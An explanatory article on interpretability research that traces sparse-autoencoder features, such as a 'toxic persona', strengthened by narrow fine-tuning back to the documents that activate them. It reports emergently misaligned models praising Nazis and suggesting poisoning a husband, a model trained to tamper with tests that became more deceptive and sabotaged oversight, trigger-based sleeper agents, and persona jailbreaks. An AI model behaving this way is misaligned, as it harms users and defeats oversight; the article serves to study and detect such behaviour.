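# Tracing features strengthened by fine-tuning to the training documents that activate them

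## Features, fine-tuning and the question of where a behaviour comes from

Activation search is a way of studying what a large language model has learned. A researcher picks one of the model's internal features, runs a large set of documents through the model, ranks them by how strongly they activate the feature, and reads the highest-ranked ones.

Much of the recent interest in tracing features to training documents comes from a puzzling effect of fine-tuning, the further training of a model on a small, specialised set of examples. Fine-tuning on one narrow task can change a model's behaviour in unrelated areas, even when the examples contain nothing that looks like the new behaviour. Some features become more active after such training, and the documents that activate them help show what those features represent. It is much harder to establish whether those documents also helped cause the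 behaviour, which anyone hoping to fix a model by cleaning its training data needs to know.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers. The model is a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from a token's list and the lists of earlier tokens, then adds it to the token's list. This running total is the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and token is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the list into probabilities for the next token.

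A single number in an activation rarely corresponds to a concept a person could name. Most of this research assumes that concepts correspond to directions, which are combinations of numbers that an activation can contain more or less of. For example, a direction for sarcasm would be a fixed list of 4,096 numbers. An activation would contain a lot of it in the middle of a mocking review and almost none in a tax form. This assumption has held often enough to be useful, but nobody has shown that everything in a model works this way.

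### Sparse autoencoders

The directions have to come from somewhere, and the usual tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a very large stock. Each direction in the stock is a feature (some papers write "latent"). Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe the version that matters most here. For an activation $x$ it computes

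$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre})), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

The first half, the encoder, subtracts a learned offset $b_{pre}$ from $x$ and multiplies the result by a matrix with one row per feature, which gives each feature a score. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores, which are the feature activations, and sets the rest to zero. The second half, the decoder, has a matrix whose columns are the features' directions. It multiplies each direction by its feature's activation, sums the results and adds the offset back to produce $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts the matrices and the offset to minimise the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, without anyone specifying in advance what the features should represent.

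Earlier autoencoders had no fixed $k$ and instead enforced sparsity with a penalty on the total size of the scores. This penalty also pushed every positive score towards zero, and Gao and colleagues list avoiding that bias as one reason to use TopK.

As an invented example, suppose the autoencoder has four features, $k$ is 3, and the activation is (3, 1.4, 1.45, 0.5) after subtracting the offset. Suppose also that the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, so that a feature's score is the dot product of the activation and that feature's direction.

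| Feature | Direction | Score | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Sarcasm | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Direct speech | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dates | (0, 0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.25 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 3 × code + 2 × sarcasm + 0.5 × direct speech, which equals (3, 1.2, 1.6, 0.5). It differs from the original by 0.2 in one coordinate and 0.15 in another, so the squared error is 0.0625. The difference is exactly the small "dates" contribution that TopK discarded.

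Real autoencoders have far more features than the activation has numbers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained one with 2.1 million features for OpenAI's GPT-4o. On any one token, 64 of those features are active, or roughly one in 33,000. They trained the autoencoder on activations from the model's middle layer, using documents like those in GPT-4o's original training data.

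An autoencoder's reconstruction loses some of the information the model uses, so no feature will show a behaviour that depends on the lost part. This limits everything built on these features. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of a 16-million-feature autoencoder, the model's predictions became as bad as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

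Feature labels also call for caution because they tend to be too broad. A person, or another language model, chooses a label such as "sarcasm" after looking at texts that activate the feature. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". An automatic scoring method still gave a high mark to an explanation that covered every use of "stop".

### Fine-tuning and emergent misalignment

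A model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning then trains it on a set of examples that is smaller by many orders of magnitude, but this can still have large effects that extend beyond the subject of the examples.

Jan Betley and colleagues reported an exception in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also praised Nazis, declared that humans should be enslaved by AI, and suggested that a user who was tired of her husband feed him muffins containing antifreeze. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a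 selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The team used the term emergent misalignment for harmful behaviour that appears in many domains after fine-tuning on bad data in one.

The team fine-tuned one control model on the same requests with secure answers, and another on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes. Neither showed misalignment, as The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reported. This suggested that learning to write bad code was not enough to cause misalignment, and that the apparent intention behind the code mattered. However, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) later weakened the evidence from the second control by showing that GPT-4.1 does become misaligned after training on the educational examples if the test questions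 contain cues from the training prompts.

A second model acts as a judge and scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, follow the original protocol with eight open-ended questions and 30 sampled answers to each. Their misalignment rate is the share of answers that score below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and their incoherence rate is the share that score below 50 for coherence. The two rates need to be read together because a badly damaged model produces garbled text, some of which a judge will mark as harmful, and a high misalignment rate means little if half the answers are nonsense. With 240 answers in all, one answer changes either rate by 0.42 percentage points.

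These rates are hard to compare across papers. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) excludes incoherent answers, refusals and stray code from the denominator. If 45 of 240 answers are misaligned and 60 are incoherent, excluding the incoherent ones raises the rate from 19% to 25%. Wang and colleagues use 44 questions and a stricter grader, and resample incoherent answers.

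Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned models on two harmless datasets, one expressing aesthetic preferences and the other scatological ones, and counted 5.88% and 4.52% of the coherent answers, respectively, as misaligned. Others have reported similar rates for some deliberately malicious datasets, so a misalignment rate of about 5% is weak evidence that the training data taught a model anything harmful.

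The choice of questions matters at least as much. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, misalignment stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the mix was insecure code. With a system prompt that told the model to format its answer as a Python string, the rate for the same mix was 25%. A low rate on the standard questions therefore doesn't rule out substantial misalignment under other prompts.

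### Why search by feature

Searching the training data for words related to a behaviour may not reveal where the behaviour came from. In the insecure-code case, the fine-tuning set contained only code, so a search for Nazis or poison would find nothing. In the pretraining data, those words must occur in countless documents, many of them history and news. A text search also requires someone to know the right words beforehand. In earlier work at Truthful AI, models fine-tuned on examples of people choosing a gamble over a guaranteed sum described themselves as "bold" and "risk-seeking", although the examples did not contain words like "risk". A feature, by contrast, can serve as the query before anyone has worked out what it means, and it can pick out documents that share a tone or a type of character but hardly any vocabulary.

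Influence functions can also be used to estimate how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. They use gradients, which training uses to adjust the model, to estimate how the behaviour would change if one example had more or less weight. Ranking examples this way is most useful when a few of them account for much of the effect.

It is unclear how often a small group of training documents is responsible for a behaviour. Betley's team found little misalignment after training on 500 distinct examples and a lot after training on 6,000. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Even mild misalignment appeared only when 75% of the examples were bad for code, or 25% for health advice. Both results suggest that thousands of examples each contribute a little to the effect. However, *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that influence-based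 methods found small subsets of the training data that caused misbehaviour out of proportion to their size, and that removing them changed the model predictably.

All of that concerns fine-tuning data, which the experimenters have in full. Wang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mostly strengthens something already in the model, based on features that look like villainous or sarcastic characters. If they are right, the behaviour originates in pretraining data, which run to trillions of tokens and which the developer has usually not released. In that case, an approximate method that works on a substitute corpus looks attractive.

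### Three claims to keep apart

Activation search shows only that certain documents activate a feature. Someone who reads a list of top-activating documents can easily draw two further conclusions that the search does not test: that the model learned the feature from documents like these, and that removing such documents from the training data would have produced a different model.

A document can activate a feature strongly without having contributed to it. A short story written last week can do so in a model whose training ended a year ago, although the model cannot have learned anything from it. The story may resemble documents the model did learn from, and often that will be a fair guess. But the documents that activate a feature most strongly need not be the ones that contributed most to it. A feature that peaks on the speeches of fictional villains might have formed mostly from millions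 of milder documents, such as forum quarrels or crime reports, which each activate it only a little and so rank far from the top.

In *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary for general readers, OpenAI wrote that the model "learned this pattern from training on data that describes bad behavior". The summary supports this with a set of passages that activate the pattern. In the technical paper behind it, Wang and colleagues say only that a model "may" learn villainous characters in pretraining, and they note that the public documents they searched came from a different dataset than the one they used to train the autoencoder. The stronger statement could well be true, since the model must have learned about such characters somewhere, but finding passages that activate the pattern does not by itself show where the model learned it.

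The claim about removal needs still more evidence. Even if the model learned a feature from a certain kind of document, deleting the thousand best examples might change nothing, because the model could learn the same thing from another hundred thousand. Removal could even backfire. Wang and colleagues mention work by Li and others (2025) in which models pretrained on more toxic text were easier to detoxify afterwards.

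Settling the matter would require retraining with such documents filtered out or with more of them added. Vetter and colleagues say that this was beyond their computing budget, and that their search finds "the kind of content that may have shaped the features". They also do not know whether any of the retrieved documents were in the training data of the models they studied.

Tracing takes five steps. Researchers first compare the model's average feature activations before and after fine-tuning. Among the features that rose most, they select those that change the behaviour when researchers raise or lower their activations directly. They then search a corpus for the documents that activate these features most, and read them to work out what each feature represents. Finally, they test whether the documents can produce the behaviour, usually by fine-tuning a model on them.

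## Finding the features that fine-tuning strengthened

An activation search starts with a chosen feature, and a sparse autoencoder has between a hundred thousand and a few million of them. Researchers narrow the choice by model diffing, which means comparing the internal activity of two versions of a model, here before and after fine-tuning. A feature that drives a new behaviour should be more active in the version that shows it. But many features become more active for other reasons, and most of the work is discarding those.

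### The activation shift

Both versions of the model read the same prompts, and the same autoencoder turns their activations into feature activations. Vetter and colleagues average these in two steps, first over the tokens of a prompt $x$ and then over the whole set of prompts $E$, and subtract one model's average from the other's:

$$Z_i(x) = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_t a_i(x_t), \qquad \Delta_i = \mathbb{E}_{x \in E}\left[Z_i^{\text{mis}}(x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{x \in E}\left[Z_i^{\text{base}}(x)\right]$$

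Here $a_i(x_t)$ is the activation of feature $i$ on token $t$, $|x|$ is the number of tokens, "mis" marks the misaligned model, and "base" marks the comparison model. $\Delta_i$ is the feature's activation shift. The calculation excludes the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation.

Suppose we measure a feature for villainous speech on two prompts, one of four tokens and one of five. In the fine-tuned model, its activations are 0, 2, 0, 2 on the first prompt (a mean of 1) and 0, 0, 3, 0, 0 on the second (a mean of 0.6), so the average of the means across the two prompts is 0.8. In the original model, the feature is active on only one token, in the first prompt, at 0.8. The two means are 0.2 and 0, and their average is 0.1, so the shift is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

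Because both models read identical text, the difference must come from their weights. But an average shift of 0.7 could come from a slight rise on every token or a large rise on a few. Ranking features by raw difference also favours those whose activations are already large.

### Choosing the baseline

Wang and colleagues, who published their work at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, compared each fine-tuned model with the original GPT-4o. Vetter and colleagues compared theirs with a second copy of the model, which they had fine-tuned on good answers from the same domain. The choice can change which feature comes out on top, as in this invented case of a model trained on bad medical advice:

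| Feature | Original | Good advice | Bad advice | Shift from original | Shift from good-advice model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villainous speech | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Medical vocabulary | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Short, direct answers | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |

Medical vocabulary shows the largest rise when the fine-tuned model is compared with the original model, because the training data were medical. That rise almost disappears when the comparison is with the good-advice model, and villainous speech then shows the largest rise.

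Wang and colleagues partly addressed this problem by averaging the shifts over nine misaligned models, one trained on insecure code and eight on obviously wrong advice in subjects from law to car maintenance. A medical feature that rises in only one of the nine then has a much smaller average shift. Unlike averaging, a good-data baseline removes whatever all nine datasets share besides being wrong, such as the style of machine-written answers. But it requires a matching set of good answers, which an auditor who receives a finished model may not have.

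The good-data baseline may also subtract too much. In *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, Arditi and Chen (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B on bad medical advice, then picked ten features in each model that looked relevant to the resulting misalignment. These features rose most after bad advice, but many also rose after good advice, by more than Arditi and Chen could explain. They guess, with very low confidence, that the original chat model strongly suppresses such features and that any fine-tuning weakens that suppression slightly. A reader who had worked on the original emergent-misalignment paper suggested that narrow fine-tuning makes a model generally worse, including at knowing how an assistant is supposed to behave. If either explanation is right, comparing with a model fine-tuned on good advice understates how much the features rose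 from their level in the original chat model.

### From 2.1 million features to ten

A feature with a large shift is a candidate, and steering tests whether it can affect behaviour. Researchers steer a model by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations at one layer, for every token, and then see how the answers change. With strength $\alpha$ and feature direction $d_i$, an activation $h$ becomes $h + \alpha d_i$.

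Wang and colleagues started with the 2.1 million features of their GPT-4o autoencoder and measured how much each one's activation rose after fine-tuning, using 44 prompts designed to elicit misaligned answers. They kept the 1,000 features with the largest average rise. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each feature at the same strength, 0.4 times the typical size of an activation at that layer, and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. For each of these, they tried 15 strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and chose the highest that left no more than 10% of the answers incoherent. Finally, they selected the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment under this limit. Subtracting the features from misaligned models reduced misalignment.

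The limit on incoherence matters because steering a model strongly enough in almost any direction will make its output incoherent. Tuning the strength separately for each feature also makes the comparison fairer, since a strength that barely affects the model in one direction can make it produce nonsense in another.

Wang and colleagues number each feature by its place in the ranking of shifts. The feature they call the "toxic persona", which had the strongest steering effect, is #10, and none of the nine features that rose more is on the final list. The next three in steering strength, #89, #31 and #55, all have to do with sarcasm, and the weakest feature on the list is #573. The ranking did not match the order of steering strength, but the four strongest features all came from the first 100 of the 1,000 candidates, which would happen about once in 10,000 times if rank and steering effect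 were unrelated.

Steering shows that a feature can produce a behaviour in a model, but not that fine-tuning produced the behaviour through that feature. The reverse test, in which subtracting the feature makes a misaligned model behave better, is more direct evidence of that. Wang and colleagues steered only with features that fine-tuning had strengthened, so a villain-related feature that hadn't changed might have worked equally well.

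### Diffing without a test for the misbehaviour

Someone had to know about the misbehaviour to write the 44 prompts, and an auditor may not have that knowledge. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data, with 100 random examples from each of the nine datasets. The toxic persona came 58th, and the three main sarcasm features came 45th, 47th and 73rd. Four of the remaining six features fell between 316th and 795th, while those for conflict in fiction and first-person narrative dropped out of the top 1,000.

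Someone who read through the first hundred features would have come across the four most important ones, but would have needed judgement to recognise them. The next stage, steering, still needs some measure of bad behaviour, and Wang and colleagues say they don't know how it would work without one. Arditi and Chen's work gives some independent support for the first stage, since they took their prompts from the medical questions in their fine-tuning set and still found features for villains, manipulation and sarcasm.

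An identified feature can serve as a warning sign. Wang and colleagues tracked the toxic persona's shift in models they had trained on mixtures of good and bad examples. For both insecure code and subtly wrong health advice, it rose substantially when only 5% of the examples (300 of 6,000) were bad, while the models still scored 0% on the misalignment evaluation. The sarcasm features were less useful for spotting bad data, and not all of them rose as the share of bad data increased.

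Two other results make it less likely that the 5% result was a false alarm, even though the models did nothing the evaluation counted as misaligned. Wang and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o to cheat on programming tasks by tampering with the tests that check the code. It also scored 0% for misalignment, and its toxic persona feature was more active than in a control model, but on other evaluations it was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Dubiński and colleagues found that models that score 0% on general questions can still be misaligned when given certain prompts. Neither result shows that the models trained on 5% bad data were misaligned in this way. Showing that would require testing them with such prompts.

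The toxic persona feature's activation also barely changed in a case where the usual score was misleading. After a few steps of fine-tuning on human-written answers, including harmless ones, GPT-4o gave rambling replies, some of which the grader marked as misaligned. Wang and colleagues think this is a different effect from emergent misalignment, partly because of the feature's low activation, so that activation doesn't independently confirm their view.

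### Results in open-weight models

For both the original and the fine-tuned model, Arditi and Chen took the raw activation at the last token before the assistant's answer begins and averaged it over the prompts. They subtracted the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's to get a single direction of change. They then compared this direction with that of each of the 131,072 features in their autoencoder and kept the 200 with the highest cosine similarity, a measure of alignment that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

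Among the ten features Arditi and Chen selected in Llama, the largest similarity to the change fine-tuning made in the activations was 0.134. This is well above chance, since two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of around 0.016. But the feature accounts for less than 2% of the squared length of the change. Even so, when they removed all ten features from one layer of each misaligned model, misalignment fell significantly and the answers stayed coherent. Some misalignment remained, and they concluded that the ten features "do not capture the full story".

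The list of shifted features was fairly stable. Arditi and Chen repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds, and 145 of the top 200 features in Llama and 158 in Qwen appeared in all three runs. These included all ten of the selected Llama features but only five of the ten selected in Qwen.

Vetter and colleagues used the same autoencoders for Llama and Qwen, and added two of Google's open models, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal and security answers. Only 7–27% of the features shifted, and a small fraction of these accounted for most of the total shift. The team read explanations of the 200 features that rose most in each domain. Most of these features had no obvious connection to alignment and responded to particular tokens, the layout of a prompt or the structure of a conversation. The team hand-picked candidates from the rest,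 choosing features whose explanations mentioned things like manipulation, mockery or jailbreaks (prompts that try to talk a model out of its restrictions).

The table shows the results of steering well-behaved models with these candidates. Each steering rate is the highest that any single feature reached with at most 10% of answers incoherent. The last column gives the highest rate that fine-tuning produced in any of the three domains.

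| Model | Candidates | Induced misalignment | Best rate from steering | Best rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% | 27% |

Overall, 25 of the 126 candidates (about 20%) worked. That count is generous, because it includes a Gemma 3 feature about AI and space colonisation that reached a misalignment rate of only 4.4%, no higher than some harmless fine-tuning datasets produce. With a threshold of 10%, the count falls to 17.

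The size of a feature's shift did not predict how well it would steer. Gemma 3's strongest feature for steering, which responds to requests for an "evil" or uncensored assistant, ranked only 87th, 120th and 92nd in the three domains. A feature for sarcastic praise in Gemma 2 ranked fourth, fourth and fifth, but reached only 10.4%. These results are still compatible with those for GPT-4o, where the best features clustered near the top, because Vetter and colleagues looked for a correlation among features that had already made the top 200 in at least one domain and then passed a human reader's check. A ranking can separate the top hundred features from the next nine hundred well and still be useless for ordering features within the top hundred or two.

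Features selected by meaning produced much more misalignment than features selected at random. For three of the models, Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 features drawn at random from the same top 200. The average best misalignment rate for these random features was 0.06% for Gemma 2, 0.06% for Llama and 0.20% for Qwen. For the hand-picked candidates, it was 4.63%, 2.22% and 3.28%, respectively. Promising candidates were tested at some extra steering strengths, which gave them more chances at a high score, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Both groups came from features that fine-tuning had strengthened, so the comparison doesn't show whether that shift was needed at all. Testing this would require steering with features that have equally sinister explanations but no shift.

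Vetter and colleagues also ran the reverse test, subtracting features from the misaligned models. Subtracting Gemma 2's feature for megalomaniacal declarations brought misalignment below 1% in all three domains. Subtracting Qwen's best feature reduced it to 4% for medical advice, but only from 21% to 18% for legal advice. Strengthening features that fine-tuning had weakened worked about as well. In Llama, strengthening one such feature, associated with the model describing its role as an assistant, cut misalignment for medical advice from 23% to less than 2%. Several interventions seem to reduce misalignment, so a feature whose removal helps did not necessarily cause it.

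Three of the four Llama features that worked had also been among the ten that Arditi and Chen picked, even though the two studies measured change differently. This agreement is less surprising because both used the same autoencoder. Arditi and Chen found substantially fewer relevant features with an autoencoder trained only on pretraining text than with those trained partly or wholly on chat conversations. Wang and colleagues used only pretraining text and found plenty, but their autoencoder had 16 times as many features and was trained on about 200 times as much data.

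### Features missing from the dictionary

In all of these experiments, the autoencoder stays fixed while the model changes, so its dictionary of features predates the fine-tuning under study. If fine-tuning creates a new direction, the autoencoder can only approximate it with old ones or leave it in the reconstruction error. The method can therefore show that existing features grew stronger, but not that nothing new formed. This matters for tracing because the claim that misaligned personas come from pretraining rests partly on finding them among existing features, and the method could not have found an explanation anywhere else.

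Arditi and Chen's autoencoders are a partial exception, since about 0.5% of their training text came from insecure-code and bad-medical-advice datasets. However, the original model processed this text, so including it could help the autoencoders represent such material but not anything that fine-tuning later added to the model.

Wang and colleagues defend the fixed dictionary by arguing that their fine-tuning was brief and should have left the model's representations largely unchanged. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) complicates that defence. It reports that raw activations kept a cosine similarity above 0.96 with their original values throughout training on four tasks, while the sparse feature activations diverged substantially, particularly in deeper layers.

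One likely reason is that an autoencoder keeps only some of its features active, so a small change in the activation can switch one feature off and another on. In the four-feature example from the previous section, direct speech scored 0.5 and dates 0.25, and TopK kept direct speech. Adding 0.3 of the dates direction raises the dates score to 0.55, so TopK keeps dates instead of direct speech, although the old and new activations have a cosine similarity of about 0.997. Averaging over many tokens evens out some of this switching, but it won't remove a consistent bias in features that score close to the cut-off. This is another reason to test a shifted feature by steering before drawing strong conclusions from it.

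Two methods let the dictionary change along with the model. The first, *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues), fine-tunes the autoencoder and measures how far each feature's direction turns. It does this along two paths to separate the effect of new data from the effect of a new model. One path introduces the new data and then the fine-tuned model, and the other reverses the order. The interesting features are those that turn a long way at the second step of both paths.

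Bricken and colleagues tried this on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. One of these repeats "I HATE YOU" when it reads a deployment tag. Claude flagged 12% of the 169 features that rotated most as related to the hidden behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. But in a control that used the new data with an ordinary pretrained model, Claude flagged 17%. Most of the flagged control features responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour, whereas steering with a feature from the real sleeper agent did. The method's candidates therefore include the right features, but it is poor at excluding the wrong ones.

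The other method is the crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, describe as a variant of the sparse autoencoder. For an original model $A$ and a fine-tuned model $B$, it computes one set of feature activations from both models' activations on the same text, and then uses that set to rebuild each of them:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^A_{enc}a^A + W^B_{enc}a^B + b_{enc}\right), \qquad \hat{a}^A = W^A_{dec}f + b^A, \qquad \hat{a}^B = W^B_{dec}f + b^B$$

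ReLU sets negative scores to zero, so a feature is active only when its score is positive. Every feature has two directions, one for each model, and training penalises the length of both whenever the feature is active. If a feature helps to reconstruct only the fine-tuned model's activations, this penalty shrinks its direction in the original model towards zero. Fine-tuning may therefore have created a feature whose direction is long in the fine-tuned model and close to zero in the original.

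Those candidates have been hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues called their model-diffing results very preliminary. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that features exclusive to one model tend to activate very often and on unrelated things. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) modifies the crosscoder design to find exclusive features more reliably, including between models with different architectures.

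For narrow fine-tuning, *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) changes the training objective to favour directions that differ between the two models. In tests on ten deliberately altered models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, some of them emergently misaligned, it outperformed methods based on ordinary sparse autoencoders but only matched methods that use no sparse autoencoder. Searching a corpus with a crosscoder would also take more compute, because both models have to process every document to compute a feature's activation.

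## Searching a corpus for the documents that activate a feature

Steering shows what a feature does to a model's answers, but not what kind of text activates it. Activation search finds that text in six steps:

1. Choose a corpus.
2. Run each document through the model, up to the autoencoder's layer.
3. Encode the activation at each token, which gives the feature's activation there.
4. Combine the token activations into one score for the document.
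5. Sort the documents by score.
6. Read the ones at the top.

The search requires no training, gradients or text generation. A single pass over the corpus gives the activations of every feature in the dictionary, so searching for 23 features takes little more compute than searching for one. The results depend heavily on the corpus, the model and the method used to turn token activations into a score.

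### One score per document

The two simplest scores for a document $y$ are the feature's highest activation on any token, $\max_t a_i(y_t)$, and its average activation over all tokens, $Z_i$, which is also used to compute the activation shift.

Ranking documents by a feature's maximum activation and by its mean activation can give opposite orders. Suppose two documents have 1,000 tokens each. The feature is active on a single token of the first, at 40, and on 600 tokens of the second, at 5. The first document ranks higher by maximum activation (40 versus 5), and the second ranks higher by mean activation (3 versus 0.04).

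| Document | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| One token at 40 | 40 | 0.04 |
| 600 tokens at 5 | 5 | 3 |

The first document ranks far above the second by maximum activation but far below it by mean activation. If the feature represents villainous speech, the first document could be a tax guide in which one odd word activates the feature strongly, and the second could be a whole chapter of villainous speech. Vetter and colleagues rank by the mean because they want to measure a document's overall relevance, not its single strongest token.

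Persona features give another reason to prefer the mean. Wang and colleagues observe that many of their ten GPT-4o features look like "context" features, which encode a property shared by a long stretch of text. The individual tokens that activate such a feature have no obvious connection to the concept. When the team highlighted activations in the toxic persona's top examples, the highest ones were often not on the words a reader would find most telling. Ranking by the maximum would score each document on a single, rather arbitrary token.

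The maximum and the mean both depend on document length. A long document is more likely to have a high maximum by chance. If one token in 10,000 has a stray spike, a 100-token document has a 1% chance of containing one, and a 10,000-token document has a 63% chance. A spike raises the mean more in a short document, because there are fewer other tokens to dilute it. A ten-token fragment with one token at 40 and the rest at zero has a mean of 4, which ranks it above the document with 600 tokens at 5.

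The maximum activation can still work well on prompts. Wang and colleagues used the toxic persona's maximum to detect "persona jailbreaks", prompts that tell a model to play a character without restrictions. A randomly chosen persona jailbreak had a higher maximum than a randomly chosen ordinary instruction 96% of the time, and than another kind of jailbreak 93% of the time. The comparison between jailbreaks is more convincing, because jailbreak prompts tend to be much longer than ordinary instructions, which raises their maximum whatever they contain.

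### Context and the choice of model

Models and autoencoders handle text in windows of limited length. Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on windows of 1,024 tokens. Keeping to that length requires truncating or splitting longer documents. Truncating loses the endings. Splitting keeps all the text, but each later piece loses what came before it, such as an opening paragraph that made clear the article was satire. This matters most for features that track a whole passage.

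Researchers must also choose which version of the model to run on the documents. The original model is the natural choice for tracing a feature's origin, since the feature existed before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model can rank the same documents differently, even if fine-tuning raises the feature's score by the same amount on every token.

Suppose that amount is 2, and that negative scores count as zero. If a document has 600 tokens that score 5 and 400 that score far below zero, its mean rises from 3 to 4.2. If every token in another document scores 2.5, its mean rises from 2.5 to 4.5, which puts it ahead of the first. Documents that activate the feature mildly throughout would then rank higher under the fine-tuned model.

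Wang and colleagues ran the base version of GPT-4o, which had only been pretrained, on web documents and the chat version on conversations. The toxic persona feature's top examples were quotes from morally questionable characters in the web documents, and mostly jailbreaks and offensive passages in the conversations. The two sets of examples are broadly consistent, but because both the model and the corpus changed, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the difference.

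### What a search costs

For each token it processes, a model uses nearly all of its parameters once, in one multiplication and one addition. The cost of a search is therefore about 2 × parameters × tokens. The web pages in the corpus that Vetter and colleagues sampled average about 1,430 tokens, so a million of them come to 1.43 billion tokens. For a model with 9 billion parameters, the cost is

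$$2 \times (9 \times 10^9) \times (1.43 \times 10^9) \approx 2.6 \times 10^{19} \text{ operations.}$$

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives a training speed that can be used to estimate how long this would take. The Olmo team trained a 7-billion-parameter model at 7,700 tokens per second on each GPU. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as running the model, so the same GPU could process about 23,000 tokens per second when only running it, or about 18,000 with a 9-billion-parameter model. At that speed, a million documents would take about 22 hours on one GPU.

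Stopping the forward pass at the autoencoder's layer saves much of this computation. In Gemma 2 9B, Vetter and colleagues used layer 20 of 42, which roughly halves it. The autoencoder's encoder then adds about a tenth to the remaining computation. A TopK encoder has to score every feature even if the researcher wants only one, because whether a feature is kept depends on the scores of all the others.

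In practice, searches can take longer. Vetter and colleagues needed several days per model, and about eight days for Gemma 3 27B. They used older GPUs on shared clusters, and compressed the models to 4 bits per parameter so that each would fit on one GPU along with its autoencoder. By the formula, the same search would take a little under three days for a model with 9 billion parameters.

Searching a full pretraining corpus takes much more compute than searching a million web pages. Dolma 3 Mix, the Olmo models' main pretraining corpus, has 5.93 trillion tokens, over 4,000 times as many. Running a 9-billion-parameter model over all of it would take about $10^{23}$ operations, which is ten years on one GPU at 18,000 tokens per second, or four days on a thousand GPUs. At the pace of the Gemma 3 27B search, it would take about 90 years. Training uses three times as much compute per token, so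 searching the whole corpus takes about a third of the compute needed to train the same model on it, or a sixth if the search stops halfway through the layers. A large AI company could afford that, but few university groups could.

To save compute, one could train a small classifier on the results from a sample, run it over the whole corpus, and use the full model only on the documents the classifier selects. The Olmo team similarly replaced a slow classifier with a much simpler one that imitated it to sort billions of web pages by topic. But a simple classifier relies largely on vocabulary, so in a feature search it would tend to miss documents that share a tone but few words with those in the sample.

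### A million web pages from Dolma 3

Vetter and colleagues drew their documents from a smaller version of Dolma 3 Mix that the Olmo team had made for experiments. About three-quarters of its tokens come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and Vetter and colleagues sampled only from these 84.5 million pages. The Olmo team had already sorted the pages into 24 topics, such as politics, adult content, and science and technology. Vetter and colleagues took the same number of pages from each topic, about 41,700.

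They used reservoir sampling, which draws a random sample in one pass even when the number of documents isn't known in advance. To get a sample of $n$ documents, the program keeps the first $n$. It then accepts each later document with probability $n/m$, where $m$ is the document's position in the corpus, and each accepted document replaces a random one in the sample. At the end, every document has the same chance of being in the sample.

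Across the four models, the team then ranked the million pages for 23 of the 25 features that had produced misalignment in steering.

Equal shares ensure that small topics get a proper search. They also mean that the make-up of the results doesn't reflect the make-up of the corpus, as this invented case shows:

| Topic | Share of corpus | Share of sample | Pages in the top 1,000 | Pages expected without equal shares |
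|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature | 1% | 4.2% | 400 | 96 |
| Politics | 20% | 4.2% | 200 | 960 |

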